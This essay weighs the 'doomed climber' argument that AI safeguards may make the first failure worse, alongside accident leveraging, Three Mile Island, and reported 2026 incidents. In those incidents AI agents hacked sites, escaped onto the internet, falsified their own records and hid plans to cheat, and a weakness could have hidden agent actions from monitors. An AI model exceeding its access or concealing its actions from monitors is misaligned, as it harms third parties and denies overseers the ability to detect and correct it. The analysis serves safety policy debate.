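Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a rock climber four feet above the ground who asks for chalk to improve her grip. An onlooker is certain that she will fall eventually. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk she will get higher first, and the fall may kill her. They conclude that it would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though it is safety equipment.

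Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure sooner or later.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. If people adopt safety measures, they should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

On this argument, nobody should adopt safety measures. Luck can change the outcome of a particular failure, just as a climber may land on a pillow after a high fall or on a spike after a low one, but the argument is about averages, and higher falls are worse on average.

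Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use "failure" to mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the escapes of 2026 would count. They also exempt safeguards that don't help a technology become more dangerous, such as sterilizing surgical instruments or locking a front door.

### What happens after the first failure

Suppose that an AI failure in year 0 would kill 10,000 people and that this toll doubles with each year the failure is delayed. A failure in year 2 would kill 40,000 people, and one in year 4 would kill 160,000. A safeguard that delays the first failure from year 2 to year 4 would therefore make it four times as deadly.

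This comparison covers only the first failure. Suppose instead that AI fails every two years without the safeguard and every four years with it, and consider the total damage over eight years.

| Assumption | Damage without the safeguard | Damage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first failure counts | 4 | 16 |
| Later failures count too | 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 | 16 + 256 = 272 |
| Lessons from the first failure halve all later damage | 4 + 8 + 32 + 128 = 172 | 16 + 128 = 144 |
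| Lessons from the first failure cut all later damage by 90% | 4 + 1.6 + 6.4 + 25.6 = 37.6 | 16 + 25.6 = 41.6 |
| Only the first failure counts, but the safeguard also cuts its damage by 90% | 4 | 1.6 |

If later failures are also counted, the safeguard is beneficial, because the failure in year 4 happens with or without it. An early failure is worth having only if its lessons reduce later damage by more than 85%. When only the first failure is counted, the safeguard is still worthwhile if it also reduces the damage by more than 75%.

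Only the climber's first fall matters, because it ends her climb. The comparison with AI therefore holds only if the first failure would stop people from building more powerful systems, or teach them nearly everything they need to know. People can also learn from failures that a safeguard catches, since a company that stops an escaping agent can study the attempt without anyone getting hurt.

### Three replies to the argument

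Optimists deny that a failure is certain. In the example, suppose the safeguard either prevents failure for good or delays it until year 4. If the chance of preventing failure for good is above 75%, the expected damage is below 4 units. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they think fallible people and the perfection barrier make that unlikely.

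Their answer is correct if the damage can keep doubling every year. With a 60% chance of failure each year, the first failure does 6 units of damage on average. That average rises to 11 units if the chance is 55%, and becomes infinite at 50%. But at 10,000 deaths per unit, the damage would reach the entire human population after about 20 years and could not double again. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that there may be no maximum, since AI could torture people instead of killing them. They accept that if there is a maximum, the argument applies only until a failure might destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks AI has already reached that point has no reason to want a failure sooner.

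Another group, whom they call holists, compares whole futures instead of first failures. One holist argues that people learn more from a worse failure, just as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, then by the same reasoning it makes every climb worse. This reply is weak, because a safeguard can make the first failure worse and still reduce the total damage, as the table shows. Their better reply is that organizations may be too slow to apply the lessons before AI changes again.

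A second holist thinks the benefits of AI outweigh even a final disaster, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reasonably dismiss as too speculative. A third imagines a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the town will then be attacked first. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree, but point out that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. Letting the village be destroyed would save lives on average if it raised the town's chance of survival by more than one in 15, but it would also mean leaving 2,000 people to die for an uncertain benefit to others.

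The remaining reply is to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to ordinary measures that do this, but they doubt that such measures could prevent a final catastrophe, because cancelling the effects of a failure takes very precise work, like cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. They add that such measures might make the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose the damage a failure would cause doubles every year and reaches 16 units in year 4. If a failure that was certain in year 4 becomes equally likely in years 2 and 6, the average date stays the same but the average damage rises to 34 units. They don't show that real measures have this effect, and in this example a measure that also cut the damage by more than 53% would still lower the average damage.

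The largest concession Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make is that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, even if the climber goes higher because of them. Handles make a fall less likely, and a climber who slips can grab one to slow herself down. Many AI safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. Isolation, for instance, makes an escape less likely and also limits what an agent can damage. Training a model to seem well behaved is closer to chalk if it mainly reassures a company enough to build a more powerful one.

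### Using accidents to win restrictions

A small failure can stop AI from becoming more powerful only if someone turns it into a lasting restriction. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI use accidents to push for one, a strategy they call accident leveraging. Without an accident, the whole world would have to agree about a danger that many people doubt, and then give up something that each company and country has reason to want. An accident might make the danger harder to deny, but people would still have to decide what to ban, which could be anything from systems above a certain level of ability to all machine learning.

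Cappelen and colleagues reply to critics that nothing in this proposal supports causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. People typically allow an accident in that sense when others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know that they could have prevented it. In a looser sense everyone allows accidents, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them.

This distinction works well for a campaigner or legislator who responds to an accident. It does not excuse an engineer who leaves a monitor switched off in the hope that an early failure will lead to a ban, because preventing failures is the engineer's job. Anyone who builds safeguards would therefore have a moral reason not to act on the doomed-climber argument, even if they accepted its first three premises.

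In their commentary *Automation and its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred question whether accident leveraging is feasible and suggest that mass disruption from rapid automation is more likely than an accident to prompt a ban. If so, faster automation might be safer, because it would cause more unrest. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good historical example of unrest over jobs that led to a permanent ban. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in 19th-century England, failed, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired by worries about automation. Unrest in one country also puts little pressure on others, and AI becomes harder to remove the more an economy uses it.

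Sterri and Skjelbred are right that a ban needs broad public support, which mass unemployment might produce more reliably than a technical incident. But accidents, unlike unrest over unemployment, can cross borders. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and got past restrictions on an Australian government website, which gave people in those countries their own reasons to demand action.

### How OpenAI responded in 2026

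OpenAI twice paused some of its work after failures in 2026. Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause from 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | A research model gained limited internet access |
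| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller-scale training and tests | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |

The August pause was only part of the response to the attack. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the jobs resume one at a time as they met stricter security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

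OpenAI says these measures caused significant cost and delay. It also now rewards its models in training for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for help or stopping safely. It is teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. Both changes address causes of the July attack.

The first set of lessons was not enough to prevent the September failure, although OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such events. According to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today, the research model got onto the internet even though its training already penalised that kind of escape. TechSpot reported that OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training and to start a new run with more alignment work.

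Before OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The most advanced training now runs offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported in November. OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

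One part of this response fits the doomed-climber argument well. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The safeguards therefore allowed it to continue building more powerful models, just as chalk lets the climber go higher. But they were also partly like handles, because they took weeks to install and limited what an escaping model could reach.

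### How rivals and governments responded

Fortune (2026) reported that leaders of other AI companies first responded by demanding more detail about how the attack had happened, within days of OpenAI's announcement in July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained at the time that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

Anthropic went further after finding break-ins of its own. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. TechSpot reports that their call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so companies that try to slow down together may face legal trouble.

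Some politicians tried to use the accidents to win new rules. In August the American congressman Ted Lieu cited "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass a bill that year, according to his office's website. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump soon told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, Condon reported.

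The accidents of 2026 led mainly to more safeguards and short delays. The American bill would make AI easier to stop, but would not limit how powerful it could become. This is a poor result for accident leveraging, although a disaster that killed thousands might have a much greater effect than attacks that killed nobody. It is also evidence against the doomed-climber argument. If development continues after small failures, preventing one does not remove a chance to stop development. The lessons so far also fall well short of the 85% reduction in later damage that would justify an early failure in the example.

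### Three Mile Island

An accident with few or no victims can still transform an industry. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no known immediate deaths, but American regulators then approved no new nuclear plant for construction until 2012. The plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut for more than six years, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

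The accident reinforced a decline that had already begun. Power companies had cancelled about 40 planned reactors since 1973, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident also did not halt the projects with the most money behind them, and power companies went on to complete 53 reactors that were unfinished at the time. AI companies are in a very different position, because their systems' abilities are growing fast and investment is strong.

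Regulators could also act quickly because reactors needed a licence, which let them keep a reactor shut without first proving in court that it was dangerous. No foreign rival would build a better reactor during the shutdown and take its customers. In America, training an advanced AI model requires no comparable licence.

The nuclear industry shrank, but it also learned from the accident. In 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of problems. No American power reactor has melted down since. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at a constant rate of one meltdown per 3,800 reactor-years, American reactors would still have had about a 30% chance of avoiding another. The lessons also did not prevent a far worse accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in 1986.

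The Three Mile Island accident itself followed a missed warning. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send its customers clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident. Similarly, what OpenAI's staff learned from the alarm of 27 June did not reach the leaders who needed it.

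Restrictions that follow an accident can also harm people. The United States burned more coal than it would have if it had built more reactors, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. A ban on advanced AI would likewise delay any medical or scientific benefits the banned systems might have brought. Whether a ban is justified despite that delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which an accident with limited harm does not establish.

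### Warnings that nobody sees

People can learn from small failures only if they notice them. Ajeya Cotra doubts that another warning as clear as the attack on Hugging Face will come before it is too late, because future groups of agents could better hide the evidence of their actions and AI companies could hide the problem. The July agents had already begun to falsify their own records.

If AI agents get better at hiding their violations, the danger could grow while the number of known cases falls. Suppose agents break their limits 20 times in one year and people notice 90% of the cases, then 100 times the next year and people notice only 10%. The public would hear of 18 cases and then 10, and might conclude that safeguards were working, although failures had become five times as common.

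Attempts to correct bad behaviour could contribute to this, because a model penalised for revealing a plan to cheat may still cheat but stop writing the plan down. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in August that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise it.

Warnings have continued since July, so Cotra's fear has not come true so far. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. Those cases show that people can still catch many failures, but not how many they have missed.

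In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that their trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had uncovered several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. The reviewers found these weaknesses by looking for them rather than waiting for an agent to do damage. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the reviewers have not checked the repairs.
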